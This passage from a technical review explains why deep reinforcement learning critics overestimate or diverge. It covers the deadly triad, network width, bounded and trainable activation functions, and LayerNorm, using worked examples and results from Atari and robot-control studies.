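Yue and colleagues accept the link between similar features and divergence but dispute the cause. The DR3 theory assumes that the critic fits its targets almost perfectly and that noise determines which solution it reaches. Yue and colleagues argue that in practice the error is usually not near zero, and they derive self-excitation from how unnormalized networks extrapolate, without relying on noise. They also found that the DR3 penalty made no real difference on a difficult maze task, even after a thorough search for a good setting.

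This objection is strong for a diverging critic, whose errors are large. It is weaker for the experiments in which Kumar and colleagues continued training a critic that already performed well, because the loss stayed small while the inner products rose and the policy got worse. The two accounts may well apply to different stages. Noise could slowly make consecutive pairs more alike while the values are stable, and self-excitation could take over if the largest eigenvalue becomes positive.

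### The deadly triad

Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and learning from data collected by another policy the "deadly triad". In terms of the matrix A, function approximation lets an update on X change the values at X*, bootstrapping carries that change into the targets, and off-policy data provide too little correction at X*. Removing any one of the three breaks this feedback loop, although DQN often works with all three.

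Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues investigated why value estimates grow too large in 57 Atari games. They tested 336 combinations of settings on each game, running each combination three times for about 20 million frames. With clipped rewards and γ = 0.99, no return could exceed 100, so they called any larger estimate "soft divergence".

With ordinary Q-learning and no target network, value estimates passed 100 in 61% of runs. The share was 94% when the target used only the next reward before bootstrapping, and 21% when it used ten observed rewards. Sampling transitions with large errors more often, which shifts the data further from what the agent would normally experience, raised the share from 52% to 77%. Estimates often exceeded a million and then fell back below 100, but no run in the study ended in numbers too large for the computer to represent.

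A small change to the one-weight example reproduces this recovery. The critic now predicts w(φ + u), where u is a second weight. Changing u moves both predictions by the same amount, in proportion to w. As w grows, this shared effect dominates the kernel, and the two predictions respond almost equally, much as in the harmless case where both features are 1. With training only on the recorded pair, in very small steps from w = 1 and u = 0, the predictions stop growing at 81 and 90. These satisfy the learning rule, because 81 = 0.9 × 90, but the true values are still 0. When van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues trained on both states equally often, the values rose at first and then fell to 0.

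### What network size does

A table never diverges in this way because it stores each value separately, so training on one doesn't change the others. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues expected larger networks to behave more like tables and be more stable. But with ordinary Q-learning, soft divergence rose from 53% of runs for small networks to 67% for larger ones. With Double Q-learning, it stayed near 10% at every size. The smallest network had 4 and 8 channels in its two convolutional layers, followed by 64 hidden units, and the largest had 32 and 64 channels, followed by 512 hidden units.

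Larger networks nevertheless scored higher. The best combination of settings used the second-largest network and ordinary Q-learning, with ten observed rewards before bootstrapping. Across the study, high values tended to go with poor scores, but some agents with values around 1,000 still played reasonably well, probably because the values of their actions stayed in roughly the right order.

The instability may have arisen because networks of all sizes used Adam with the same step size. In Yue and colleagues' analysis of a diverging critic under Adam, the length of the weight vector grows at a rate proportional to the square root of the number of weights, so four times as many weights would make it grow twice as fast. The Atari study did not adjust the step size to test this explanation.

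Recent work suggests that the effect of a network's size depends heavily on the rest of its design. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) varied the width from 256 to 4,096 units in critics that already included regularization and residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Wider critics fitted their targets better on transitions held out from training. Narrow critics got worse on these transitions when the batches were large, apparently because each update improved the fit for some state-action pairs at the expense of others.

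Fu and colleagues tested whether the narrow critics' targets or their limited capacity caused this by training a second critic only to fit the first one's targets. A wide second critic trained on a narrow critic's targets still did badly on held-out transitions, while a fairly narrow one trained on a wide critic's targets did well, so poor targets were the main problem. This supports the expectation that larger networks separate inputs better, but performance was measured by the gap between a critic's predictions and its own targets, which can be small even when both are far too high.

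Without normalization, a large network can make training unstable. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained Soft Actor-Critic, a method that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied, on the two-legged Walker2d robot. They stopped a run when its critic's loss or its values exploded. With 16 updates per step, they stopped all 10 runs with networks 2,048 units wide within 30,000 steps, and none of the 24 runs with networks 256 units wide within 40,000. The two groups differed in actor width, critic width and batch size, each 256 in one group and 2,048 in the other, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

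Two further results concern performance rather than values. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that performance fell severely with densely connected critics of 33 and 139 million parameters, especially without residual connections, and that removing many of the dense connections helped. At much smaller sizes, *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026) found that critics with 256 units per layer gave more consistent results across runs than critics with 64. It used an actor-critic method other than Q-learning, so the maximum may have mattered less.

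### When fresh experience breaks the loop

Suppose the agent in the one-weight example can act. It tries the overrated action, which has feature 2, and the episode ends without a reward. The prediction is 2w, the target is 0 and the gradient is 2, so the update is

w ← w + 0.1 × (0 − 2w) × 2 = 0.6w.

One such update can undo six of the original ones, but not seven, since 1.08⁶ × 0.6 is about 0.95 and 1.08⁷ × 0.6 is about 1.03. If the action instead leads back to the same state, where the agent would take it again, the target is 1.8w and the update only multiplies the weight by 0.96, so it takes two corrections to undo one original update. Whether new data stop the growth therefore depends on what they contain and how often training uses them. This is one reason why many updates per step of experience are risky.

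More generally, if the greedy next pairs are the recorded pairs in a different order, no eigenvalue of A can have a positive real part. In the example with two transitions, this would reduce the factor of 1.5 to 1. Equal errors would then shrink, changing by −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 times the learning rate at each step. Yue and colleagues make a similar argument for data collected by a policy close to the current one.

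Offline data can come closer to this condition if they contain complete episodes, because the state that ends one transition then starts another, and training updates its value directly. Yue and colleagues removed this advantage by keeping only a random 1% or 10% of the transitions in D4RL robot datasets. Value estimates diverged in all the offline methods they tested on these sparse datasets, including methods that keep the policy close to the data or deliberately lower uncertain values.

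Their forecasts don't apply to online learning, because new transitions keep changing the kernel's direction. Bu and colleagues could still examine how the values grew in their online runs. With a constant kernel, the logarithm of the values would rise in a straight line, as in the one-weight example. In all 72 exploding runs they examined, this rise slowed over time. That fits the power-law growth that Yue and colleagues derived for Adam better than exponential growth, though other growth patterns would also slow in this way.

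Values exploded in some runs even though the agents collected their own experience throughout. At four updates per step, this happened within 80,000 steps in 31 of 64 Walker2d runs with the wide networks. Bu and colleagues continued eight runs on Ant, a four-legged robot, to 200,000 steps. Values exploded early in four of them. In the other four, the average value climbed to between 8,000 and 70,000, then fell to a few hundred without any intervention. It was rising again in three of those four when the experiment ended.

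## Activation functions other than ReLU

A ReLU unit outputs any positive input unchanged, so ReLU critics extrapolate linearly, and their outputs grow quickly once their weights start to grow. Some other activation functions level off, some oscillate, and some change shape during training. Each of these properties changes what a critic predicts outside its training data.

### Outputs for very large inputs

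The table gives the outputs of several functions for an input z. ELU matches ReLU for positive inputs but approaches −1 as the input becomes more negative. SiLU multiplies z by the sigmoid of z, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as z increases.

| Function | z = −10 | z = 10 | z = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| SiLU | −0.0005 | 9.9995 | 100 |
| ELU | −1 | 10 | 100 |
| tanh | −1 | 1 | 1 |
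| sine | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.51 |
| z³/(1 + z²) | −9.9 | 9.9 | 99.99 |
| z²/(1 + z²) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| z/(1 + z²) | −0.099 | 0.099 | 0.01 |

The bottom three rows are rational functions, which are ratios of polynomials. For large inputs, a rational function grows linearly if the numerator's degree (its highest power) is one higher than the denominator's, and faster than linearly if it is higher by two or more. The function levels off if the degrees are equal and returns to zero if the denominator's is higher. If the coefficients are trainable, training can move a function from one case to another. For example, if the coefficient of z² in the denominator of the first rational function shrinks to zero, the function becomes z³, and its output at 10 rises from 9.9 to 1,000.

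SiLU rounds off ReLU's corner but is almost identical to ReLU beyond it, so a SiLU critic also follows straight lines far from its data. With tanh, predictions flatten out instead. *Function Extrapolation with Neural Networks and Its Application for Manifolds* (2024) cites a proof of this contrast, in which ReLU networks approach a linear function and tanh networks a constant as the input goes to infinity. Putting tanh into the small network from the first section gives

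Q(x) = 1 + 2 tanh(x − 1) − tanh(2 − x).

At x = 100 this is 4, whereas the ReLU version predicted 199. Its output stays between −2 and 4 for every input.

A tanh network that flattens out at 4 still overestimates if the true value at x = 100 is 0. When actions have limits, the network may also not flatten out within the allowed range. In the earlier one-action example, the data ended at 0.5 and the allowed range at 1, and a tanh critic could keep rising all the way between them. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020), neither the ReLU nor the tanh network fitted to a sine wave continued the wave beyond the training points, and the tanh network was only slightly smoother.

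### Bounded units in a critic

Bounded units also affect the feedback between updates. In Yue and colleagues' test, multiplying all the weights of a three-layer ReLU critic by 5 multiplied its output by about 125. In a tanh critic, the hidden values stay between −1 and 1, so the same change raises the limit on the output only 5-fold.

*CrossQ* (Bhatt, Palenicek et al., 2024) tested several activations in the critics of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) on six simulated robot tasks. The critics had no target network, and removing it normally makes a ReLU critic prone to divergence. Critics with ReLU, ELU or GLU (a gated unit with unbounded output) were highly unstable in most tasks. Those with tanh, sine or ReLU6 (ReLU capped at 6) did not diverge, and their value estimates had a fairly low bias.

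The stable functions all have bounded outputs. Smoothness can't explain this split, because ELU is smooth and ReLU6 has two corners. Bhatt and colleagues call this a small exploratory experiment and don't offer a theory. They measured the bias on the agents' own experience, so the result concerns stability during online learning more than accuracy on unseen actions.

A bounded activation function such as tanh doesn't guarantee stability either, since the output weights can still grow. Suppose a tanh unit outputs 0.5 for a recorded state-action pair and 0.9 for the greedy next pair, and training changes only the output weight w. With zero reward and γ = 0.9, the prediction is 0.5w and the target is 0.81w. At a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1 + 0.1 × 0.31 × 0.5 = 1.0155, so the values grow without limit, though much more slowly than in the original one-weight example, where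 the factor was 1.08.

### What saturation costs

The flat ends of tanh also slow learning. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z), which is 1 at z = 0, about 0.07 at z = 2 and about 0.0002 at z = 5. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes across layers, so three layers with inputs around 2 shrink a gradient to about 0.00035 of its size, before counting the weights. This is the vanishing gradient problem. A unit deep in its flat region is saturated, meaning that its output barely changes with its input, so training barely changes its weights.

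ReLU units can also get stuck, at zero. Kooi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Hadamard Representation*, counted dormant units, which give nearly the same output for every input, in DQNs trained on eight Atari games. About 60% of ReLU units and 40% of tanh units were dormant, yet the tanh networks scored worse. ReLU also did better than tanh on 51 games with PQN, a faster variant of DQN.

Their explanation is that a dormant ReLU unit contributes nothing, whereas a saturated tanh unit keeps sending 1 or −1 to the next layer. Suppose three units in the last hidden layer are stuck at 1, 1 and −1, and their output weights for some action are 4, 2 and 1. Together they add 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 to that action's Q-value in every state, including unfamiliar ones. In the game Seaquest, the stuck units' contribution grew to be comparable to that of the working units.

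Such an offset can be negative, and the rest of the network can learn to compensate for it on familiar states. In a DQN, the offset can also differ between actions, which would favour some of them whatever is on the screen. Kooi and colleagues did not compare the Q-values with returns, so their result explains how tanh might distort a critic but does not show that it causes overestimation.

One remedy for saturated tanh units is to multiply the outputs of two tanh layers, unit by unit, so that a product gets stuck only if both its factors do. If the factors saturated independently, the share of dormant units would fall from 0.39 to 0.39² ≈ 0.15. It fell only to 0.30, so the factors evidently tended to saturate together. The change still raised the normalized DQN score from 0.91 to 1.03, while doubling the width of the hidden layer lowered it to 0.49.

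Saturation can also build up in continuous control. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that the share of inactive units in a SAC agent with tanh activations kept rising during training on the four-legged Ant robot, even with a method that repeatedly reset the units that were learning least.

### Periodic activations

A sine unit is bounded but keeps oscillating outside the range of the training data. A critic built on sine units can therefore predict peaks where no data support them, and the maximum over actions will tend to select those peaks.

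In the usual design, only the first layer uses sine, and ReLU layers follow. Their inputs lie between −1 and 1, so the critic's output is bounded for any fixed weights. *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features* (2021), by Li and Pathak, uses a different first layer,

F(x) = (sin(2πBx), cos(2πBx), x),

where B is a trainable matrix. The unaltered x at the end gives the ReLU layers an unbounded input again, so this critic can still extrapolate linearly.

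*Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues, 2024) compares sine and ReLU first layers in SAC critics. The sine critics learned faster on some tasks. Their weights grew during training, which made the sine units oscillate faster, so critics that started at different frequencies ended up with similar, rapid oscillations unless the initial frequency was very high.

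Rapid oscillation makes a critic sensitive to small changes in its input. When the researchers added moderate noise to the observations at test time, the sine layer's features changed, on average, more than five times as much as the ReLU layer's. On a running task with a four-legged robot, the agent with a sine critic scored about 250 under this noise late in training, compared with about 400 for the agent with a ReLU critic. With little noise, the sine critic's agent scored higher. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced the drop in performance under noise, but ReLU critics with weight decay still did as well or better on every task.

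These tests measured returns, so we can't tell from them whether the noisy states led to overestimates. But they suggest a trade-off. Sine features separate nearby inputs, so an update at one input should raise fewer values elsewhere and weaken the feedback that causes divergence. This separation also gives the critic less information for estimating the value of a state that is only slightly new.

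*CACTO-SL* (2023) trained critics for a point moving around a C-shaped obstacle. The critics with sine layers learned that states inside the obstacle have low values, and ELU critics did almost as well, but the ReLU critic still overestimated those states after 10,000 updates. Training also fitted the slope of the value function, which may have put ReLU at a particular disadvantage because ReLU's slope changes only in jumps.

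### Trainable rational functions on Atari

Delfosse and colleagues, whose relative measure of overestimation appeared in the first section, let training choose the activation's shape. Delfosse and colleagues use the rational function

R(x) = (a₀ + a₁x + … + a₅x⁵) / (1 + |b₁x + … + b₄x⁴|),

and gradient descent adjusts the ten coefficients along with the network's weights. The absolute value keeps the denominator at 1 or more, so the function never divides by zero. The coefficients start at values that make R resemble Leaky ReLU, a version of ReLU with a small slope for negative inputs.

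All the units in a layer share one function, so a DQN with four hidden layers has 40 extra parameters, compared with well over a million weights. In a second version, the joint rational, the whole network shares one function and has only ten extra parameters. Delfosse and colleagues intended this sharing to limit overfitting.

They chose the degrees 5 and 4 so that the function could imitate a residual connection, R(x) + x. Write R as P/D, leaving out the absolute value as their proof does. Then

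R(x) + x = (P(x) + xD(x)) / D(x),

and since xD(x) has degree 5, the sum is another rational function with the same degrees. Equal degrees would have made the function level off. With degrees of 5 and 4 it normally grows linearly, as ReLU does, so a limit on large outputs can't explain the results.

#### Scores

The agents were trained on 15 Atari games with five random seeds per game. The scores below are percentages, with random play at 0 and a human player at 100. DQN and Double DQN used Leaky ReLU.

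| Game | DQN | Double DQN | DQN, rational | DQN, joint rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 1.85 | 48.9 | 242 | 168 |
| Breakout | 558 | 286 | 1,134 | 1,210 |
| Jamesbond | 8.62 | 10.7 | 308 | 312 |
| Kangaroo | 11.8 | 17.2 | 107 | 193 |
| Pong | 101 | 91.3 | 107.0 | 107.3 |
| Seaquest | 0.57 | 2.17 | 16.3 | 18.4 |
| Time Pilot | 14.9 | 6.61 | 341 | 253 |

Both rational versions outscored DQN and Double DQN in all 15 games. Each exceeded the human score in 11 games, compared with three for DQN and two for Double DQN. DQN with SiLU exceeded it in one game, as did DQN with SiLU in its convolutional layers and SiLU's bounded derivative in its fully connected layer. PELU, a trainable form of ELU with three parameters per layer, exceeded it in six.

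But the ordinary agents were unusually weak. On a similar scale, van Hasselt and colleagues had reported 70% for DQN in Asterix and 180% for Double DQN, against 1.85% and 48.9% here. This may be partly because the table shows scores at the end of a long training run. Delfosse and colleagues found that Double DQN only postponed a drop in scores, often past the point where most researchers would have stopped training. In Seaquest, the best raw score of any ordinary DQN agent during training was 7,440, but the final average was 250, compared with 6,603 for rational agents. Much of the rational agents' advantage therefore came from keeping what they had learned.

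#### Overestimation

Delfosse and colleagues measured relative overestimation by dividing the error by the return. By this measure, the agents with rational activation functions overestimated no more than Double DQN, even though they used the ordinary DQN target.

Each agent played its own games, so the agents were not compared on the same states. The better agents also had higher returns, which lower the ratio even if the error stays the same. An error of 10 gives a ratio of 2 for an agent with a return of 5 and 0.2 for an agent with a return of 50. Some of the reduction may therefore reflect better play rather than smaller errors. The measurements also came only from the agents' own play, so they don't show what the rational critics would have predicted for OOD inputs, such as unfamiliar screens or actions that the agents avoided.

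Delfosse and colleagues attribute the benefits to adaptability, which they call neural plasticity. As an agent improves, it reaches new parts of a game and its returns change, so an activation function that can keep changing shape should help it adjust. To test this, they froze the functions that agents had learned in each game and trained new agents with them. The new agents did better than those with Leaky ReLU, but in games whose screens change as play progresses, they generally did worse than agents whose functions kept adapting. In games that change little, freezing sometimes worked better.

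This is reasonable evidence that adaptability improves scores, though part of the gain evidently came from a suitable fixed shape. The comparison did not measure overestimation, so the claim that adaptability makes value estimates more accurate is more speculative. Delfosse and colleagues doubt that overestimation fully explains the drops in scores, since Double DQN considerably reduced overestimation in games such as Seaquest and Time Pilot but did not prevent the drops.

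### The same idea in continuous control

Surdej, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness*, found the opposite effect with robots. They trained SAC with rational functions in its actor and critic, using ten updates per step, on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and 15 from MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks. Their functions had degrees 3 and 2 and were also initialized to approximate Leaky ReLU.

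On the DeepMind tasks, agents with rational functions performed about as well as agents with ReLU, though overestimation rose with the number of updates per step. In many MetaWorld tasks, the critics overestimated severely and the agents learned nothing useful. One of these tasks was Sweep. After about 650,000 steps, the function in the critic's second hidden layer was

f(x) = (3.86x³ + 123x² − 375x − 1114) / (|0x²| + |0x| + 1).

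The denominator is about 1, so at x = 10

f(10) ≈ 3,860 + 12,300 − 3,750 − 1,114 ≈ 11,300.

At an input of 10, a ReLU unit would have output 10. This activation function has a slope of about 3,200 there, so changing the input by even 0.1 moves the output by more than 300. With a denominator of 1 + x², the same numerator would have given an output of about 112.

Surdej and colleagues attribute the explosions to the size of the rewards. MetaWorld's larger rewards produce larger losses and gradients, which push up the coefficients. The larger coefficients produce larger predictions, which raise the loss again. The powers of x make this worse. At x = 10, with a denominator of 1, increasing the coefficient of x³ by 0.01 adds 10 to the output.

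### Why layer normalization did not cure it

If large inputs to the activation function were the whole problem, layer normalization should have solved it, because it keeps those inputs close to zero. When Surdej and colleagues added it, the function learned in Sweep became

f(x) = 65x³ + 2.4x² + 59x + 11.6,

again with a denominator of about 1. At x = 1 this is 138, and at x = 2 it is about 660. The inputs were small, but the coefficient of x³ was now 65 instead of 3.86. Normalizing the input to a function does not limit the function's own coefficients, and the critic could still reach very large values by increasing them. Explosions even appeared in some tasks where they had not occurred without normalization.

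### Forcing the output towards zero

Surdej and colleagues therefore changed the formula itself:

f(x) = (a₃x³ + a₂x² + a₁x) / (|b₂x²| + |b₁x| + 1 + |x/c|⁴).

The new term |x/c|⁴ has no trainable coefficient, so training can't remove it. Its power is one higher than the numerator's highest power, which forces the output towards zero for very large inputs. A radial-basis output layer decays similarly, but with distance from chosen centres. The new function also drops the constant a₀, so that f(0) = 0. Putting it back increased overestimation in tests on both sets of tasks.

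This example uses the first Sweep function without its constant and sets c = 2, a value from one of the published examples. At x = 10, the numerator is 12,410 and the denominator is 1 + 5⁴ = 626, so the output falls from about 11,300 to 20. At x = 100, it is 0.8. But at x = −2, where the new term is only 1, the output is still about 606. The constraint limits the output for distant inputs but does little for moderate ones, so the function also needs reasonable coefficients. In practice, the gradients of the coefficients stayed much smaller with the constrained version, and the explosions stopped.

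Many agents with high update-to-data ratios also use resets, which periodically return the network's weights to fresh random values. Across the two benchmarks combined, the results were as follows:

- Constrained rationals with resets had the highest scores.
- Constrained rationals without resets did about as well as ReLU with resets.
- The original rationals did significantly worse, even with resets.

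On MetaWorld alone, the constrained version without resets fell slightly behind ReLU with resets and stopped improving late in training. With resets, it was about level with ReLU. The advantage also disappeared when BroNet, a larger modern architecture, replaced the critic. Constrained rationals then learned a little more slowly than ReLU at first and ended at about the same level. The constraint fixed a serious fault in rational functions, but the case for preferring them to ReLU in continuous control is modest.

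#### Less adaptability

The constraint made rational functions less adaptable, and adaptability was the reason Delfosse and colleagues had recommended them. Surdej and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits, reshuffling the labels for each of 60 tasks. Networks with the constrained functions lost the ability to learn new labels sooner than networks with the original functions. In one constrained function, the coefficient of x² in the denominator had reached 87, and the output at x = 10 was only about 0.016. Many units contributed almost nothing because their inputs were beyond ±100, where the output was close to zero.

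Penalizing large coefficients prevented this decline in the digit test but lowered scores in reinforcement learning, except with BroNet. On a different sequence of 20 image-classification tasks, the constrained functions adapted better than ReLU or the original rationals. The loss of adaptability is therefore real but depends on the test, and neither the digit test nor the image-classification sequence involved a critic.

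### Why the two studies disagree

The degrees are an unlikely explanation. Both studies used a numerator one degree higher than the denominator, so both functions grow linearly unless the denominator's coefficients are zero. Surdej and colleagues also tried degrees 5 and 4 and found no benefit, but they reported this only for the constrained version. Their denominator takes the absolute value of each term separately, so terms can't cancel one another, which should make it safer than the one used on Atari.

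Continuous actions are a more likely explanation for the difference between SAC and DQN. SAC's actor follows the critic's gradient toward actions with higher estimated values, and a steep activation function in the critic makes that gradient steeper. An Atari DQN has no actor, and its only input is the screen, whose pixel values have fixed limits. Surdej and colleagues suggest that the inputs to Atari networks also change less during training.

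In continuous control, more updates per step led to more overestimation. To test whether this also happens on Atari, Surdej and colleagues ran 20 seeds on five games with 1, 16 and 32 updates per step. They used SPR, a method designed to learn from only 100,000 steps of play. The original rationals did not explode even at 32 updates per step, though the gradients of their coefficients grew somewhat as the number of updates increased. Constrained rationals with resets had the highest average score, but the confidence intervals were too wide to show that they were the best.

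This makes it unlikely that a high ratio is enough to cause the explosions. The test has two weaknesses, though. First, at a ratio of 32, 100,000 steps allow about 3.2 million updates, roughly half as many as the Sweep critic had received when its function reached 11,300. Second, SPR predicts probabilities over a fixed range of returns, as the Rainbow agent does, so its Q-values can't explode no matter how large the hidden values become.

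The size of the rewards may matter most, since DQN usually clips them and Surdej and colleagues blame large rewards for the explosions in MetaWorld. Running the same SAC agent on the same tasks with rescaled rewards would test this. Changing the starting coefficients gave a less clear result. In MetaWorld, only functions that started with large coefficients solved the tasks, perhaps because the coefficients in the denominator, which restrain the output, were also larger.

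### Recent controlled comparisons

*Rational Neural Networks have Expressivity Advantages* (2026) compares ReLU, SiLU, GELU (a smooth function much like SiLU) and rational functions in offline learning, using the same algorithm and network for each. The rational functions add only 80 parameters. The paper argues that they are efficient because one low-degree rational function can take the shape of whichever fixed function suits the task.

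The comparison tests extrapolation only mildly, because both algorithms already guard against unseen actions. Implicit Q-Learning computes its targets without evaluating such actions, and TD3+BC keeps the actor close to the recorded ones. In one actor network, training had concentrated the function's bends where inputs were most common. If the same happens in critics, the function's shape for rare inputs is a by-product of fitting the common ones, as with the polynomials that van Hasselt and colleagues fitted to incomplete samples.

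In *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Lillo and Cheney (2025) tested how activation functions affect a network's ability to keep learning, both in image classification and on simulated robots whose environments changed during training. They found that a function's shape for negative inputs and its tendency to saturate strongly affected how well a network adapted, and they used this finding to design two smooth variants of Leaky ReLU. A critic that adapts quickly may correct its errors sooner, but only if the agent collects data that exposes them.

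The best activation function can differ between parts of the same agent. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that ELU consistently helped the critic and the observation encoder, while ReLU remained better for the actor. ELU keeps a gradient for negative inputs, so inactive units can recover, but it limits high predictions no more than ReLU does.

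## Normalization layers

A normalization layer rescales many hidden values together to a standard size, whereas an activation function works on each hidden unit separately. This rescaling keeps growth in one layer from automatically carrying over into the next. LayerNorm is now commonly added to critics because it limits how high their predictions can go on inputs far from the data.

### The limit on a critic's output

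Suppose a hidden layer has d units, whose values for some input are h₁ to h_d before the activation function. LayerNorm computes the mean μ and variance σ² of these d numbers and replaces each one with

ĥᵢ = ηᵢ(hᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + βᵢ.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The gain ηᵢ and the shift βᵢ are trainable and normally start at 1 and 0. With those starting values, the squares of the d normalized numbers add up to almost exactly d, so the length of the hidden vector is about √d for practically any input.

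A ReLU can only shorten this vector, because it replaces the negative entries with zero. The critic then takes a weighted sum with the output weights v and adds a constant c. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of a weighted sum is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

|Q| ≤ ‖v‖ · ‖ReLU(ĥ)‖ + |c| ≤ √d ‖v‖ + |c|,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. For a layer of 256 units, √d is 16. If the output weights have length 2 and the constant is 0, no input can have a prediction above 32.

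Ball and colleagues give the limit as ‖v‖, omitting the factor √d. LayerNorm scales the entries of the hidden vector to variance 1, which gives the vector length √d rather than 1. There is still a limit, but at width 256 it is 16 times as high as their derivation implies, and gains above 1 can raise it further.

A critic with one input x and three hidden units shows the effect. The hidden values are x, 0.5x + 1 and −x, and the output weights are 2, 1 and 1.

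| x | Hidden values | After LayerNorm | Q with LayerNorm | Q without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1.5, −1 | 0.46, 0.93, −1.39 | 1.85 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 10, 6, −10 | 0.93, 0.46, −1.39 | 2.31 | 26 |
| 100 | 100, 51, −100 | 0.98, 0.40, −1.37 | 2.35 | 251 |
| 1,000 | 1,000, 501, −1,000 | 0.98, 0.39, −1.37 | 2.35 | 2,501 |

Once x is large, multiplying it by ten multiplies all three hidden values by almost exactly ten, and LayerNorm cancels this scaling. The prediction therefore flattens out, as it does with tanh.

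However, the prediction levels off at a value higher than any inside the dataset. If the dataset covers x from 0 to 1, the highest prediction in that range is 1.85, and a search for the highest value would still choose an input far outside it. The bound depends on the weights and not on the values in the data, so it doesn't establish Ball and colleagues' conclusion that the values of unseen actions are unlikely to be much higher than those in the data. In this example the bound is √3 × √6 ≈ 4.24, more than twice the highest prediction inside the dataset.

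#### Growing weights

The bound also rises if the output weights grow, and neither LayerNorm nor tanh prevents this. Suppose the three normalized values are 1.22, 0 and −1.22 for a recorded state-action pair, and 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71 for the greedy next pair. Both vectors have length √3. Only the first unit is active after the ReLU, so if its output weight is w, the two predictions are 1.22w and 1.41w.

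With no reward and γ = 0.9, the target is 1.27w, slightly above the prediction. If training changes only the output weights and the step size is 0.1, each update multiplies w by about 1.006. A positive w therefore grows slowly but without limit.

The ReLU makes this growth possible by shortening the two vectors by different amounts. If they had stayed the same length, an update to the output weights could not have raised the value of the next pair more than that of the recorded pair. Some output layers make the lengths equal again by rescaling the final features to a fixed length.

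### Learning online with prior data

When Ball and colleagues added LayerNorm to the network in their disc demonstration, its predictions stayed bounded outside the disc, where the true distance from the centre keeps increasing.

In their main experiments, an agent learns online with the help of an existing dataset. Their method, RLPD (Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data), builds on SAC and draws half of every training batch from the agent's own experience and half from the prior data. It also uses LayerNorm, ten critics and, on tasks without camera images, 20 updates per step.

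Without LayerNorm, SAC trained on these mixed batches could have diverging Q-values on complex tasks, and learning became unstable. Adding LayerNorm to the critic stopped the divergence and improved performance. These results are direct evidence about the size of the Q-values, but they don't show how closely the stable values matched the returns.

The remaining comparisons are of scores on the Adroit tasks, in which a simulated hand has to spin a pen, open a door or move a ball, with a reward only for success. Removing LayerNorm lowered the average score and made results vary much more between runs. Ball and colleagues then cut the prior data from 500 trajectories to the 22 recorded from human experts. RLPD still outperformed the best earlier method, but without LayerNorm it made no progress on any of the three tasks.

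With the full data, LayerNorm slightly lowered the average score on the ball task. Its effect was mixed on tasks where a robot only has to run, which Ball and colleagues had expected because ordinary online methods already do well there. LayerNorm seems to help most when the data are narrow and rewards are rare.

Ball and colleagues preferred LayerNorm to a penalty on unfamiliar actions because the penalty discourages exploration, and some unfamiliar actions may be good. This reasoning holds only if the agent can try an overrated action and correct its value. They stress that RLPD is not an offline method, and their runs that sampled only the prior data support this.

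### Keeping updates local

Yue and colleagues explain the benefit of LayerNorm differently. Without it, the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network grows with distance, so an update can have its largest effect far from the data. At a point λ times as far out as a recorded input, LayerNorm changes each part of the gradient:

- The gradient for the output weights is the normalized hidden vector after the ReLU, which settles to a constant, as in the table above.
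- The gradient for the hidden weights multiplies the input, which grows like λ, by the slope of LayerNorm, which shrinks like 1/λ. The product also settles to a constant.
- The gradient for the hidden biases contains only the slope, so it shrinks to zero.

The kernel therefore has an upper bound along any ray. In the network with 10,000 hidden units described earlier, adding LayerNorm made an update's effect strongest at the updated point and weaker farther from it.

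Yue and colleagues call this an intuitive explanation, not a rigorous proof that training will be stable. Smaller kernel values lower the upper bound on the largest eigenvalue, but that eigenvalue can still be positive, in which case errors grow, as in the example with growing weights. The experiments are therefore more convincing than the theory.

#### Five ways to regularize a critic

The main comparison used TD3, a refinement of DDPG that uses two critics, on recorded data from a two-legged walking robot. Yue and colleagues removed the slowly updated target network to make divergence easier to observe, and tracked the largest eigenvalue (SEEM) and the Q-values.

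| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Penalizes large weights | Diverged much like the ordinary critic |
| Dropout | Switches off random hidden units during training | Diverged much like the ordinary critic |
| WeightNorm | Trains the length and direction of a weight vector separately | Lower SEEM and milder divergence |
| BatchNorm | Normalizes each unit across a batch of inputs | Low SEEM at first, then rising, with strongly oscillating values |
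| LayerNorm | Normalizes each input across the units of a layer | Low SEEM and stable values |

The comparison isn't quite even, because they applied WeightNorm only to the output layer and LayerNorm to every hidden layer.

They also compared scores on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. The score is the percentage of successful attempts. The base method was Diffusion Q-Learning, which trains a generative model as its actor and keeps it near the recorded actions. Its critic had three hidden layers. These are the results on the two datasets from the large maze:

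| Normalization in the critic | "Play" data | "Diverse" data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| BatchNorm | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| WeightNorm | 35.0 | 42.5 |
| LayerNorm, first hidden layer only | 0 | 60.2 |
| LayerNorm, last hidden layer only | 17.8 | 65.5 |
| LayerNorm, all three hidden layers | 72.7 | 66.5 |

Normalizing only the last hidden layer is enough to bound the output, but on the "play" data this version scored far below the one with LayerNorm on all three hidden layers. On the "diverse" data, normalizing only the first layer, which doesn't bound the output, did nearly as well as normalizing all three. The bound therefore can't fully explain LayerNorm's benefit. Removing the trainable gains and shifts made almost no difference.

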